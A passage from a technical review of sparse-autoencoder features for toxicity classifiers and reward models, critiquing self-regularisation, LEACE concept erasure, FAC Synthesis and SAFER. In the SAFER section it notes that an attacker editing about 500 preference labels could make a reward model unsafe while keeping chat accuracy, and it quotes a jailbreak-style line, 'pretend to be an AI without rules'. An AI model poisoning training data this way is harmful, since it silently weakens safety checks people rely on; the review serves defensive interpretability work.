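Smith and colleagues' comparison is slightly biased towards the raw classifier, because they had already used features to find shortcuts in the training data and remove them. Without that cleaning, the raw classifier would presumably have learned the shortcuts and done worse on new prompts.

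The strongest result in favor of features comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes classifiers that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a shopping company. Privacy rules required synthetic training data. On real messages, classifiers on features found more of the personal data than classifiers on raw embeddings, including extensively tuned attention-based ones. Rakuten then deployed the feature classifier.

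Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference from earlier work. The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been larger, much of the text was Japanese, and the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the embedding, which may reduce feature splitting. The classifier also labelled individual tokens rather than whole messages. Features had no advantage on English data alone. Finding a phone number is a narrower task than judging whether a message is toxic, so these results may not carry over to toxic chat.

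### Results from 2026

Newer SAEs have not clearly improved on raw embeddings for classifiers trained with labels. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), logistic regression on SAE features matched logistic regression on raw embeddings across eight text datasets but never beat it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data in which the concepts present were known exactly. Logistic regression on the raw vectors identified them with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Logistic regression was trained on labels for each concept, while the SAE had to discover the concepts without labels. A developer with labelled toxic messages can likewise train a classifier on those labels.

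*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen models, includes the simplest of the toxicity classifiers. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of harmless texts that activate it from the share of toxic texts that do. They kept the few features with the largest differences and flagged a text as toxic if any token activated one of them. In English this rule reached an F1 above 0.90, and one or two features did nearly as well as ten. With a tenth of the 4,000 labelled examples for each language, it kept about 99% of its performance.

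The researchers didn't compare this rule with a classifier on raw embeddings. Gallifant and colleagues used the same collection of toxic texts and reported an English F1 of over 0.99 for logistic regression on all features, though with a different language model. The rule was weaker in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic when it used features chosen from English texts.

Half of the *Qwen-Scope* test texts were toxic, so the F1 would be lower in a chatbot's traffic, where toxic messages are rarer. For example, a rule that flags 85% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced set but 0.68 at ToxicChat's lower share of toxic messages.

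Features may help more when there are no examples of unsafe text to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains detectors only on safe texts and flags whatever looks unusual. Giving one such detector SAE features instead of raw embeddings raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Without labels, a detector can't learn which directions in the embedding matter, so a ready-made list of concepts helps more.

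For toxic chat detection with labelled data, a raw embedding with well-chosen pooling is a better starting point than features. Features are worth testing if the training data is synthetic or in a language that the model handles poorly. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a fair test would use the same language model, layer, data split and tuning effort for both methods, and vary pooling, feature selection and classifier size one at a time. Earlier results give some reason for caution about any new result that favours features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

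### Do features make faults easier to find?

A classifier can be worth building for inspection even if it is less accurate than the one in use. The evidence for features is better for this purpose, and some of it comes from their critics. Smith and colleagues found that a feature responding to question marks was among the best at separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. Every harmful prompt in their data was an instruction, so all the questions were in the harmless set. They doubt they would have noticed this from a raw classifier alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

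Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

They then found the same fault without an SAE by running the raw classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. This is a stronger comparison than the one made by Bricken and colleagues, who looked for texts that activated single coordinates of the raw embedding. Bricken's team found polite thanks to the chatbot, but adding such thanks to harmful prompts changed few verdicts. The classifier's total score is more informative than single coordinates, which mix meanings, because it combines the coordinates as the classifier does.

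Features still have a practical advantage over this method. A raw classifier gives one score per text, and its highest-scoring texts may all show the same strong pattern, hiding a weaker shortcut such as academic formatting. Features divide the score into separate contributions that a developer can check one by one, and public collections already describe many of them. None of these studies measured how many faults people find with each method in the same amount of time, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

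Finding a questionable feature is also easier than fixing the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then kept only the top-ranked one. On two tasks with shifted test data, this raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. The shift had lowered AUROC by much more than that, because the features they kept did not work well on the new texts either.

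Simpler classifiers are even easier to inspect. Bricken and colleagues built decision trees that check one feature at a time to see whether it is active, and a tree with only three features was readable at a glance. Trees built on features did better than trees built on raw coordinates, but both were less accurate than logistic regression.

A developer can keep the raw classifier's accuracy on live traffic and use a second classifier, trained on SAE features from the same messages, only to suggest possible faults. Smith and colleagues note that the SAE can even belong to a different language model, because a fault such as the missing question marks is in the data. The developer then needs to test each suspected shortcut on the raw classifier with matched pairs.

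## Penalising a classifier for using unwanted features

Wu and colleagues developed self-regularisation, a method that uses SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts. The classifier still takes the embedding as input. A language model marks the features that are unrelated to the task, and training then penalises the classifier for weights that point along those features' vectors. On both toxic chat and reward data, the method outperformed every other training method they tried. But the experiments don't show whether it matters which features are penalised.

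### Building the list of unwanted features

The first step is to train a Top-K SAE with 65,536 features and K = 20 on embeddings from layer 16 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 4,096 coordinates. The encoder and decoder share one matrix W, whose columns are the feature vectors:

h(x) = ReLU(x·W)·Wᵀ

The training text comes from about 711,000 chatbot queries and contains 113 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what Tillman and Mossing used for their SAE.

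An SAE trained on general text may have few features for the subjects that matter in a particular task. On the toxicity training data, 29,498 of the 65,536 features never activated. The second step therefore fine-tunes the SAE on the task's own texts and trains these dead features to rebuild what the active ones miss. With the residual r = x − h(x), the loss is

L = ‖x − h(x)‖² + α‖r − ã·W̃ᵀ‖

where W̃ holds the dead features' vectors, ã keeps their 20 largest activations, and α is 0.1. For example, if the active features rebuild the embedding (3, 1, 0.5) as (3, 1, 0), the residual is (0, 0, 0.5), and training turns a dead feature's vector towards the third coordinate.

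Fine-tuning reduced the number of dead features to 12,185 on the toxicity data and from 27,796 to 15,860 on the reward data. The normalised reconstruction error fell from 0.45 to 0.23 on the toxicity data and from 0.50 to 0.34 on the reward data.

In the third step, a language model decides which features are relevant. The method's name includes "self" because the model that produces the embeddings could do this, but the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini read the ten passages that activated the feature most and summarised what they had in common, or answered that it couldn't tell. It checked the summary in a separate conversation, then used a written rubric to rate the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". With about 53,000 live features and three requests for each, the toxicity task could need up to 160,000 requests.

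A feature is unintended if it has a clear meaning and is rated anything other than "Yes". The final paper's appendix contradicts this by keeping features rated "Probably". An earlier version, *Self-Regularization with Latent Space Explanations for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (2025), uses the "Yes"-only rule throughout, so the experiments probably did too.

### What the rubrics leave out

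The earlier version also prints the rubrics in full. The toxicity rubric covers crimes, sexual offences, defamation, theft of intellectual property, requests for private information, attacks on people for characteristics such as race, self-harm and erotic content. GPT-4o-mini classified a feature for requests to find someone's home as relevant. It rejected features for the word "According" and for household repairs with Crazy Glue.

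The rubric doesn't mention jailbreaks, so GPT-4o-mini would probably mark a feature for "pretend to be an AI without rules" as unintended, although ToxicChat labels all such messages toxic. The rubric also covers only signs of harm. A feature for computer processes would not meet it, yet a linear classifier could use that feature to classify "How do I kill a frozen process?" as harmless. Penalising such features could increase false alarms on harmless messages with alarming words. Wu and colleagues did not test for this effect.

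Some of the summaries are doubtful too. GPT-4o-mini described one feature as planning or discussing illegal activities, particularly theft or robbery. Only four of the feature's ten passages mention stealing or robbing. Three others read "I'm planning a trip to an am", presumably the start of "amusement park". Because GPT-4o-mini rated the feature relevant, the classifier could use it without a penalty.

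The reward rubric counts a feature as relevant if it shows, for example, that the chatbot is polite, can answer hard questions, asks for clarification or avoids overlong answers. It excludes features of the user's question, which is sensible because both responses in a pair answer the same question. But a "Yes" rating only lets the classifier use a feature and doesn't determine whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. A feature that tracks response length could be rated "Yes" because the rubric covers overlong answers, and the reward model could still learn to reward length.

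The list may also change if the developer trains the SAE again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that some features don't reappear when training starts from different random weights. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone. A developer could screen the list this way, or train two SAEs and trust only the features that appear in both.

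### Subtracting the features and penalising the weights

The fourth step subtracts the unintended features from each embedding:

x₊ = x − ReLU(x·W₋)·W₋ᵀ

where W₋ contains only the unintended features' vectors. The fifth step trains logistic regression on the result, with an extra term in the loss:

L = cross-entropy(y, f(x₊)) + β Σ |w·v|

Here w is the classifier's list of weights, the sum runs over the vectors v of all the unintended features, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

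A two-dimensional example shows why subtraction isn't enough. Suppose the only unwanted feature has the vector (1, 0) and the classifier's weights are (2, 1). A text with the embedding (1.5, 0.3) scores 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Subtraction turns the embedding into (0, 0.3), which scores 0.3.

If a text's embedding is (−0.5, 0.3), it points away from the unwanted vector, so ReLU sets the feature's activation to zero and nothing is subtracted. The text still scores −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so the classifier can keep using the unwanted direction to lower scores.

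The penalty applies to the weights, so the sign of the activation does not affect it. It is 2β for the weights (2, 1) and zero for the weights (0, 1). With (0, 1), both texts score 0.3, with or without subtraction, because the first coordinate has zero weight.

Subtraction can also remove too much when feature vectors overlap. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) is a second unwanted vector. A text with the embedding (1, 0) activates the first feature at 1 and the second at 0.8, and subtracting both leaves (−0.64, −0.48). As written, the formula subtracts every unintended feature with a positive activation. With 30,000 randomly oriented vectors of length 1, it would subtract about 3.7 times the embedding. The experiments presumably subtracted only features among the 20 that the Top-K rule keeps, although the formula doesn't include that rule.

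### The argument against a covariance penalty

Removing a feature doesn't remove its indirect influence, as with the name Alice and gender. With readable columns, a developer can instead penalise the covariance between the unwanted feature and the classifier's output:

(1/N) Σ (zₙ − z̄) · f(xₙ)

where zₙ is the feature's activation on text n and z̄ is its average. Wu and colleagues argue that SAE features are active too rarely for this. To estimate a feature's average activation to within a margin d with 95% confidence, they calculate that a developer needs

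n = (1/p) · (1.96σ/d)²

texts, where p is the share of texts that activate the feature and σ is the standard deviation of its activation when active. With d = 0.1σ, the second factor is about 384. If 1% of texts activate the feature, n is 38,416, and they note that real datasets usually have only thousands of examples.

The problem is even worse for a typical feature. If 20 of 65,536 features are active at a time, the average feature is active about 0.03% of the time, and the formula gives 1.3 million texts. But a feature that rare can't affect many of the classifier's decisions. The academic-formatting feature that Bricken and colleagues found was active on 10% to 15% of prompts in some datasets, so the formula gives only about 2,600 to 3,800 texts for it.

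The toxicity and reward experiments also had more data than was assumed in the argument. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and Sun and colleagues took 40,000 prompts from each of the company's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A covariance penalty on the most common unintended features was therefore probably feasible and would have been a useful comparison.

The weight penalty doesn't fully replace it. Write the embedding as x = z·v + u, where z is the unwanted feature's activation, v is its vector and u is everything else. The covariance between the score w·x and the activation is then

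(w·v) · Var(z) + w · Cov(u, z)

The weight penalty shrinks only the first term. The second term, the indirect influence, comes from other parts of the embedding that vary with the feature.

Suppose texts with an unwanted property have an average embedding of (1, 0.6) and texts without it average (−1, −0.6). If the marked feature's vector is (1, 0), a classifier with weights (0, 1) incurs no penalty but still gives texts with the property an average score of 0.6 and the others −0.6.

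Wu and colleagues point out that the penalty also covers features the language model didn't mark, if they are similar in meaning to a marked one. This works when similar meanings have similar vectors, but it doesn't help with properties that merely tend to occur together, such as a hospital's name and the kind of patient it treats.

### The training data

HH-RLHF has two parts. In the helpfulness part, people asked a chatbot for ordinary help and chose the better of two responses. In the red-team part, people tried to draw the chatbot into harmful topics.

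For toxic chat detection, Wu and colleagues treated all red-team queries as toxic and all helpfulness queries as harmless, then tested the classifier on ToxicChat. For reward modelling, they trained on the helpfulness pairs and tested on RewardBench. Both tests measure performance on data from a source not used in training.

The toxicity labels record only which collection a query came from. A red-teamer may open with an innocent question, which is then labelled toxic. Any subject that is more common in one collection also helps predict the label. For instance, if questions about nail polish come mainly from people who want ordinary help, a classifier could learn that nail polish is evidence of a harmless message.

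This gives the classifier many shortcuts to learn, which favours a method that removes them. Someone who has read and labelled each training message might gain less from the method. Better data may also help more than the penalty. The simplest pooled probe from Meyoyan and Del Corro reached an F1 of 73.5 on ToxicChat, compared with 50.4 for self-regularisation, though the two studies also used different language models and pooling methods.

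The reward experiment has a similar mismatch. RewardBench includes safety questions where the better response may be a refusal, but the rubric covers only helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have marked some features of refusals as unintended.

### Results

The table gives averages over six runs. Early stopping means keeping the version of the classifier that did best on validation data, and all the later rows use it. The last two rows each show results with one part of the method removed.

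| Classifier | Toxicity F1 | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 40.81 | 67.26 |
| Early stopping | 40.99 | 69.01 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 42.68 | 69.20 |
| Spectral regularisation | 44.79 | 71.47 |
| Self-regularisation | 50.38 | 72.44 |
| Self-regularisation without SAE fine-tuning | 49.45 | 70.90 |
| Subtraction without the weight penalty | 40.78 | 67.54 |

Wu and colleagues also tried three other common techniques, which all scored less than one point away from early stopping on both toxicity F1 and reward accuracy. Asking Mistral to reason before judging gave a toxicity F1 of 33.74 and a reward accuracy of 60.82. On a third task, diagnosing diseases from 529 conversations between patients and doctors, self-regularisation raised F1 from 63.16 to 68.18. This improvement is uncertain because the scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation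 of 6.11.

Nearly all the benefit came from the weight penalty. Subtraction alone left the toxicity score unchanged and lowered reward accuracy by about 1.5 points. This fits the two-dimensional example, in which the classifier could still use negative values. Fine-tuning the SAE added 0.9 points on toxicity and 1.5 on reward. A developer might be able to skip subtraction, but no test used the penalty without it.

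The advantage over spectral regularisation on reward data is only 0.97 points. If the two classifiers disagree on a tenth of the RewardBench pairs, the margin of error on this difference is about 1.1 points. Variation between training runs doesn't capture this uncertainty, because all the runs use the same test pairs.

Reward accuracy changed little for values of β between 0.75 and 6, and peaked at 72.44 with β = 3. The paper reports this peak as its main result but doesn't say whether β was chosen using validation data. It also reports the best of several settings for some rival methods, so all these scores may be slightly too high.

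### Toxicity scores that don't fit the stated data

As with the unregularised classifier, the stated toxic share of 7.33% is too low to fit the scores of self-regularisation. That share would mean 209 toxic messages among the 2,853, and an accuracy of 75.62% means about 696 errors. Even if the classifier caught all 209, its F1 could not exceed 37.5% (2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 696)), but the reported F1 is 50.38%.

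*Granite Guardian* (2024), which presents guard models built on IBM's Granite language models, counts 362 harmful messages in the hand-labelled test set. With 362 harmful messages, the highest possible F1 at this accuracy is 51.0%, so an F1 of 50.38% is possible. The code is public, and anyone rerunning the experiment should first check which labels it loads.

Assuming 362 toxic messages, the published averages imply roughly these rates:

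| Classifier | Toxic messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 91% | 37% | 26% |
| Spectral regularisation | 97% | 34% | 29% |
| Self-regularisation | 98% | 28% | 34% |

Self-regularisation caught more toxic messages than early stopping and raised fewer false alarms. Raising the early-stopping classifier's threshold would also reduce its false alarms, but it would then catch fewer toxic messages, so self-regularisation must have ranked the messages better. Even so, it flagged more than a quarter of the harmless messages in the test.

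The two versions of the paper also give different training lengths for the classifier without regularisation, with 100 passes through the data in the first version and 50 in the final one. The classifier's toxicity and reward scores are identical to two decimal places in both versions, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

### Would random features work as well?

Wu and colleagues don't report how many features GPT-4o-mini marked, or what happens if training penalises the same number of randomly chosen features. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the features' meanings contributed to the improvement.

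The number of marked vectors matters because there are far more features than coordinates. If the marked vectors span all 4,096 dimensions, no nonzero weights can avoid them all. Weights with zero overlap with every marked vector would be perpendicular to every combination of those vectors, including the weights themselves, so they would have to be zero. In two dimensions, the weights (0, 1) avoid the vector (1, 0). If (0.6, 0.8) is also unwanted, only the weights (0, 0) avoid both, and they give every text the same score.

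As few as 4,096 marked features could span the space, which is less than 8% of the live features in the toxicity experiment. Features such as "According" are probably much more common than features about crime, so the number of marked features may well be higher than that. If the marked features span the space, the penalty can only make the classifier rely less on the unwanted features, and it doesn't guarantee that any of them will be removed. It also penalises the use of wanted features, because their vectors overlap the marked ones.

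If the vectors marked as unwanted point about equally in all directions, the penalty depends almost entirely on the length of the classifier's weight vector. It then has the same effect as an ordinary penalty on large weights, and penalising random features would work just as well.

The results for the ordinary penalties make this a serious possibility. Spectral regularisation penalises a weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Logistic regression with two classes has a single weight vector, whose spectral norm is its Euclidean length. Spectral regularisation uses no information about what any feature means, yet it achieved about 70% of self-regularisation's gain over early stopping on reward data and 40% on toxicity.

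The other baseline also penalises the length of the weights, or perhaps its square, but did about two points worse on both tasks, so the form and strength of the penalty seem to matter.

Self-regularisation may simply have applied a much stronger penalty than either ordinary penalty, whose strongest setting was 0.01. A random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions overlaps the weights by about 1.2% of their length on average. With β = 3, that equals a length penalty of about 0.037 if the code averages over the marked features, and far more if it sums them as the formula does.

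The larger gain on toxicity is the best evidence that the meaning of the penalised features matters. Self-regularisation beat spectral regularisation by 5.6 F1 points and flagged about 170 fewer harmless messages while catching about as many toxic ones. A stronger ordinary penalty might match this, but nobody has reported trying it.

A developer who wants to use the method should run that comparison, with ordinary penalties far above 0.01. The random control should use as many features as GPT-4o-mini marked, with similar activation rates and a separately tuned β. If penalising the marked features works clearly better than both alternatives, the meaning of those features probably matters.

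Higher accuracy wouldn't prove that the classifier had stopped using a particular feature. Wu and colleagues also present the method as a way to improve fairness and privacy, but their experiments measure only accuracy and F1. A developer still has to check whether the feature affects the classifier's output by using matched pairs, such as harmful prompts with and without formatting instructions.

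### Concept erasure

Another family of methods, called concept erasure, changes the embeddings so that a linear classifier can't use an unwanted property. A developer labels texts as having or lacking the property, then computes a transformation that removes it. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the label from the embedding with a lower average loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this linear guardedness.

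*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for achieving this with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings:

x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^(−½) (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. From right to left, the formula centres the embedding and rescales it so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread. P then picks out the part related to the unwanted property. The last factor undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. For a property that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction.

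In the earlier example, texts with the unwanted property average (1, 0.6) and the others average (−1, −0.6). If the two groups are equally common and each is spread evenly around its average, LEACE removes the component along (1, 0.6). The text at (−0.5, 0.3) moves to about (−0.26, 0.44), and both groups now average (0, 0). Any choice of weights therefore gives the two groups the same average score. By contrast, the weight penalty allowed the weights (0, 1), which gave the groups average scores of 0.6 and −0.6.

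This guarantee is stronger than anything the SAE method offers, but it concerns averages on the data used to compute the transformation. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, a linear score can still separate the groups as measured by AUROC. Suppose every text without the property scores 0, while 90% of those with it score 0.1 and the other 10% score −0.9, so both groups average 0. A text with the property still outscores one without it 90% of the time, and a threshold of 0.05 flags 90% of the texts with the property and none of those without it. A developer therefore still has to compare the groups' false-positive rates after erasure.

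Erasure can also overcorrect when the property is related to the label. Suppose half the messages that mention a certain social group are toxic, compared with a tenth of other messages, and toxic messages score 2 points higher than harmless ones whether or not they mention the group. The two overall averages can then be equal only if messages that mention the group score 0.8 points lower than equally toxic messages that don't, so the classifier would miss more abuse of that group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines a condition that applies separately within each value of the task label, which for toxicity would mean comparing harmless messages only with other harmless messages.

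Later methods are designed to preserve more useful information or remove more unwanted information. SPLINCE keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving the covariance between the embedding and the task label, such as toxicity. Distributional methods are meant to make the embedding fully independent of the property, so that a neural network could not recover it either. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an older approach, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the property and a transformation of limited size chosen to prevent this.

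The main disadvantage of LEACE is that it needs labels for each unwanted property, though only to compute the transformation. It can then process new messages without labels. A variant called Oracle LEACE also uses the label of every text it changes, which allows a smaller edit. In the example, it would subtract (1, 0.6) from texts with the property and add the same amount to the others. A chatbot operator would rarely have such labels for live messages.

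Labelling is manageable for one or two known shortcuts but not for thousands of unnamed ones, the case Wu and colleagues designed their method for. A developer can combine the approaches by using SAE features to find a suspected shortcut, labelling texts for that property and erasing it with LEACE. For formatting instructions, a keyword search might supply most of the labels. The developer then retrains the classifier on the changed embeddings. Because both the transformation and the classifier are linear, the developer can merge them into a single list of weights, so screening a message takes no more computation than before.

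## Using features to repair training data and rebuild reward models

Neither concept erasure nor the weight penalty of Wu and colleagues changes the training data. SAE features can also help a developer find gaps in the data or doubtful labels, and a reward model can compute its score directly from these features.

### Writing examples for missing features

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe FAC Synthesis, which finds task-relevant features that the training data never activates and writes new texts that do. FAC stands for feature activation coverage:

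FAC = (relevant features active in the training set) / (relevant features active in a reference corpus)

Suppose messages in the reference corpus activate features for burglary, drug dealing and cheating in exams, but the training set activates only the burglary feature. Its FAC is 1/3, and the method writes texts about the other two subjects. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini describes each SAE feature and rates its relevance to the task. A rating of "Maybe" or higher is enough, a looser rule than the "Yes" that Wu and colleagues required.
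2. The SAE processes the reference corpus and records each feature's highest activation in each text. A relevant feature goes on the list if it exceeds a threshold in at least one text.
3. The SAE does the same for the starting dataset. Features that are on the first list but not on the second are missing.
4. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the feature's description. The SAE picks the text that activates the feature most and the one that activates it least.
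5. The language model sees this contrasting pair and writes more texts. The method keeps only those that activate the feature above the threshold.

The SAE has the same size and training text as the one Wu and colleagues used, but it reads layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For toxicity, the method found 214 missing features using a reference corpus of 8,637 texts from HH-RLHF, and it kept 200 new texts. For reward modelling, it found 312 missing features using 4,000 helpfulness examples, which led to 300 new preference pairs.

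The new toxicity texts activated 175 of the 214 features, compared with 149 when the language model was given no contrasting pair. Many of the activations were weak, and raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduced the 175 features to 98.

A feature that appears in one reference text counts as much as one that appears in a thousand. Li and colleagues tried weighting features by how often the new texts activated them, but this made little difference to the toxicity results.

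### Separating the data from the training method

Li and colleagues measured toxicity detection by the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat, and reward models by accuracy on RewardBench. In one version of each test, they trained the final layer along with LoRA weights added throughout the language model. In the other, they used an embedding classifier, training only the final layer. The rows from Alpaca to SynAlign show other ways of generating synthetic data, with the same number of texts. All scores are percentages.

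| Training data | Toxicity, LoRA | Toxicity, final layer | Reward, LoRA | Reward, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97 | 38.97 | 62.90 | 62.90 |
| Full dataset | 49.59 | 44.31 | 71.21 | 64.66 |
| Alpaca | 50.59 | – | 63.53 | – |
| Self-Instruct | – | 44.15 | – | 67.39 |
| Evol-Instruct | 49.47 | 45.07 | 66.00 | 64.83 |
| Magpie | 44.18 | 37.97 | 72.75 | 70.24 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 50.86 | 43.68 | 72.62 | 71.68 |
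| SAO | 50.51 | 42.76 | 68.97 | 70.58 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.11 | 45.43 | 70.73 | 69.90 |
| SynAlign | 58.83 | 42.68 | 70.69 | 71.91 |
| FAC Synthesis | 62.60 | 49.12 | 76.22 | 74.76 |

The paper's main improvements, from 38.97 to 62.60 on toxicity and from 62.90 to 76.22 on reward, came from LoRA. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA on toxicity, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting, since the training set had only about 200 toxic examples.

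The baseline scores are identical in both versions, so the 23.63-point rise on toxicity may come partly from the training method. On the full dataset, LoRA scores 5.3 points higher than training only the final layer. In a fairer comparison, with the same training method on both sides, FAC Synthesis beats the full dataset by 13.0 points with LoRA and by 4.8 points with only the final layer trained.

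FAC Synthesis beats its best rival on toxicity by just under four points in both versions. With LoRA, the lead is uncertain because the scores of FAC Synthesis and SynAlign had standard deviations of 4.41 and 3.80. In the final-layer version, the standard deviations were below 1, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

The reward score for LoRA on the full dataset also needs checking, because the summary table gives 71.21 but a more detailed table gives 64.66. The lower figure is identical to the final-layer score, so someone probably copied the wrong row into the detailed table.

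For an embedding classifier, the choice of language model can matter more than the new texts. Qwen2-7B's baseline score was 51.44, already higher than Llama's score after FAC Synthesis. Texts written for Llama's missing features then raised it to 68.20.

### Do the chosen features matter?

Unlike the study of the weight penalty, this one includes a test with random features. Writing texts for randomly chosen SAE features gave a toxicity score of 50.61, compared with 62.60 for relevant features missing from the training data. Writing texts for sparse clusters of raw embeddings gave 45.57. The choice of features therefore seems to matter. But a random feature may have nothing to do with toxicity, so the test doesn't separate the effect of choosing relevant features from the effect of choosing missing ones. Writing more texts for relevant features that the training data already covers would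 show whether the gain comes from filling gaps.

Coverage also correlated strongly with the toxicity score across the synthetic datasets, at about 0.95. In the final-layer version, texts for 30% of the missing features raised the score to 45.60, about two thirds of the total improvement over the baseline. Texts for 60% raised it to 46.62.

The method tolerates some mistakes by GPT-4o-mini. Two people checked a sample of the features it had rated relevant to toxicity, and agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were not. They didn't check the features it had rejected, so the number of relevant ones it missed is unknown. When the researchers reversed 20% of the relevance ratings, the toxicity detection score fell only from 62.60 to 59.69.

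The labels on the new texts may also be wrong, because a text can activate a feature without being toxic or being the better response. In one synthetic preference pair, both responses correctly explain how to join two strings in JavaScript. The "chosen" one uses the + operator and the "rejected" one uses a built-in function. Training on this pair teaches a reward model to favour one correct answer over another for no clear reason.

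A developer could use unlabelled messages from the chatbot's own users as the reference corpus, so that the new texts target real gaps. Someone should still read the new texts before training, which is manageable if there are only a few hundred.

### Finding doubtful preference labels

Features can also help a developer decide which existing examples to remove. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. They then trained an SAE on each model's embeddings, first of general text and then of the final token of each sentence in the preference data. Each SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

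For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. It keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If h⁺ is 300, h⁻ is 100 and C is 100, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating.

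SAFER treats features with positive scores as safe and features with negative scores as unsafe. To score a response, it subtracts the unsafe activations from the safe ones and divides by the response's length in tokens. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A low pair score suggests the annotator may have chosen the less safe response.

Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. In a second experiment, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to see how much damage this would do. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions for models built on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. The "reward gap" method ranks pairs by the difference between the original reward model's two scores, so it needs no SAE.

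| Method | 4% removed, 1B | 4% removed, 3B | 5% reversed, 1B | 5% reversed, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 92.30 | 94.86 | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Random pairs | 92.97 | 94.32 | 92.84 | 93.92 |
| Reward gap | 92.84 | 94.46 | 77.70 | 81.08 |
| SAFER | 94.20 | 96.46 | 71.76 | 75.14 |

Removing 4% of the pairs gave the best safety results of the five amounts tested, from 2% to 10%. The improvement is small. The smaller model got about 14 more of RewardBench's 740 safety questions right. Reversing a random 0.5% of the labels also raised the smaller model's score, from 92.30 to 93.24, which suggests that retraining can change the score by about a point by chance. The paper also gives two different scores for the smaller model with 8% removed, 93.38 in one table and 92.86 in another. The lower figure is almost the same as the score after removing random pairs.

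Reversing labels gives much stronger evidence that SAFER finds the pairs that matter for safety. Reversing the labels on only 0.5% of pairs, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.11. Even with 5% reversed, its accuracy on ordinary chat was 91.34, slightly above the original 89.39. When the reward-gap method chose the pairs instead, chat accuracy fell to 57.54. An attacker who could edit the labels could therefore use SAFER to make a reward model unsafe without lowering its chat accuracy. A developer can use the same scores to find the most influential pairs and have people recheck them.

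A low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. For example, SAFER's highest-ranked feature has a positive score, meaning it is more active in chosen responses, yet it is described as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to the subject, which a good refusal also mentions. If so, SAFER would give a higher safety score to a response that contained the harmful material itself. Having someone read the low-scoring pairs is less risky than deleting them automatically.

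The SAE also needs to suit the data. When Shi and colleagues skipped the second stage of SAE training, removing 4% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score to 90.27.

### Reading an existing reward model

For any linear reward model, a developer can calculate what each SAE feature contributes without training the reward model again. If the reward is w·x and the SAE rebuilds the embedding x as x̂, then

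w·x = Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·(x − x̂)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its vector and b is the decoder's constant. With the weights (1.0, 0.5) from the earlier reward example, a feature with the vector (0.6, 0.8) adds 1.0 to the reward for each unit of activation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, calculates w·dᵢ for every feature. The last term is the part of the reward that the features leave unexplained.

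In an early experiment, researchers used features to find several odd preferences in a 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a factual answer raised its reward, as did telling the user "You're right". Removing the matching features from the embedding reduced these effects but usually didn't eliminate them, so other features must have carried some of the same preference.

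### Building the reward from features

In the reward model SARM, features are the only route from the text to the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first train an SAE on embeddings from the middle of a Llama model, using the final token of each text. They discard the language model's later layers and compute the reward as

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

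where zᵢ is again a feature's activation and wᵢ is its learned weight. Bradley-Terry training on about 80,000 preference pairs then sets the weights. The SAE's encoder stays fixed, but the language model's remaining layers continue to train.

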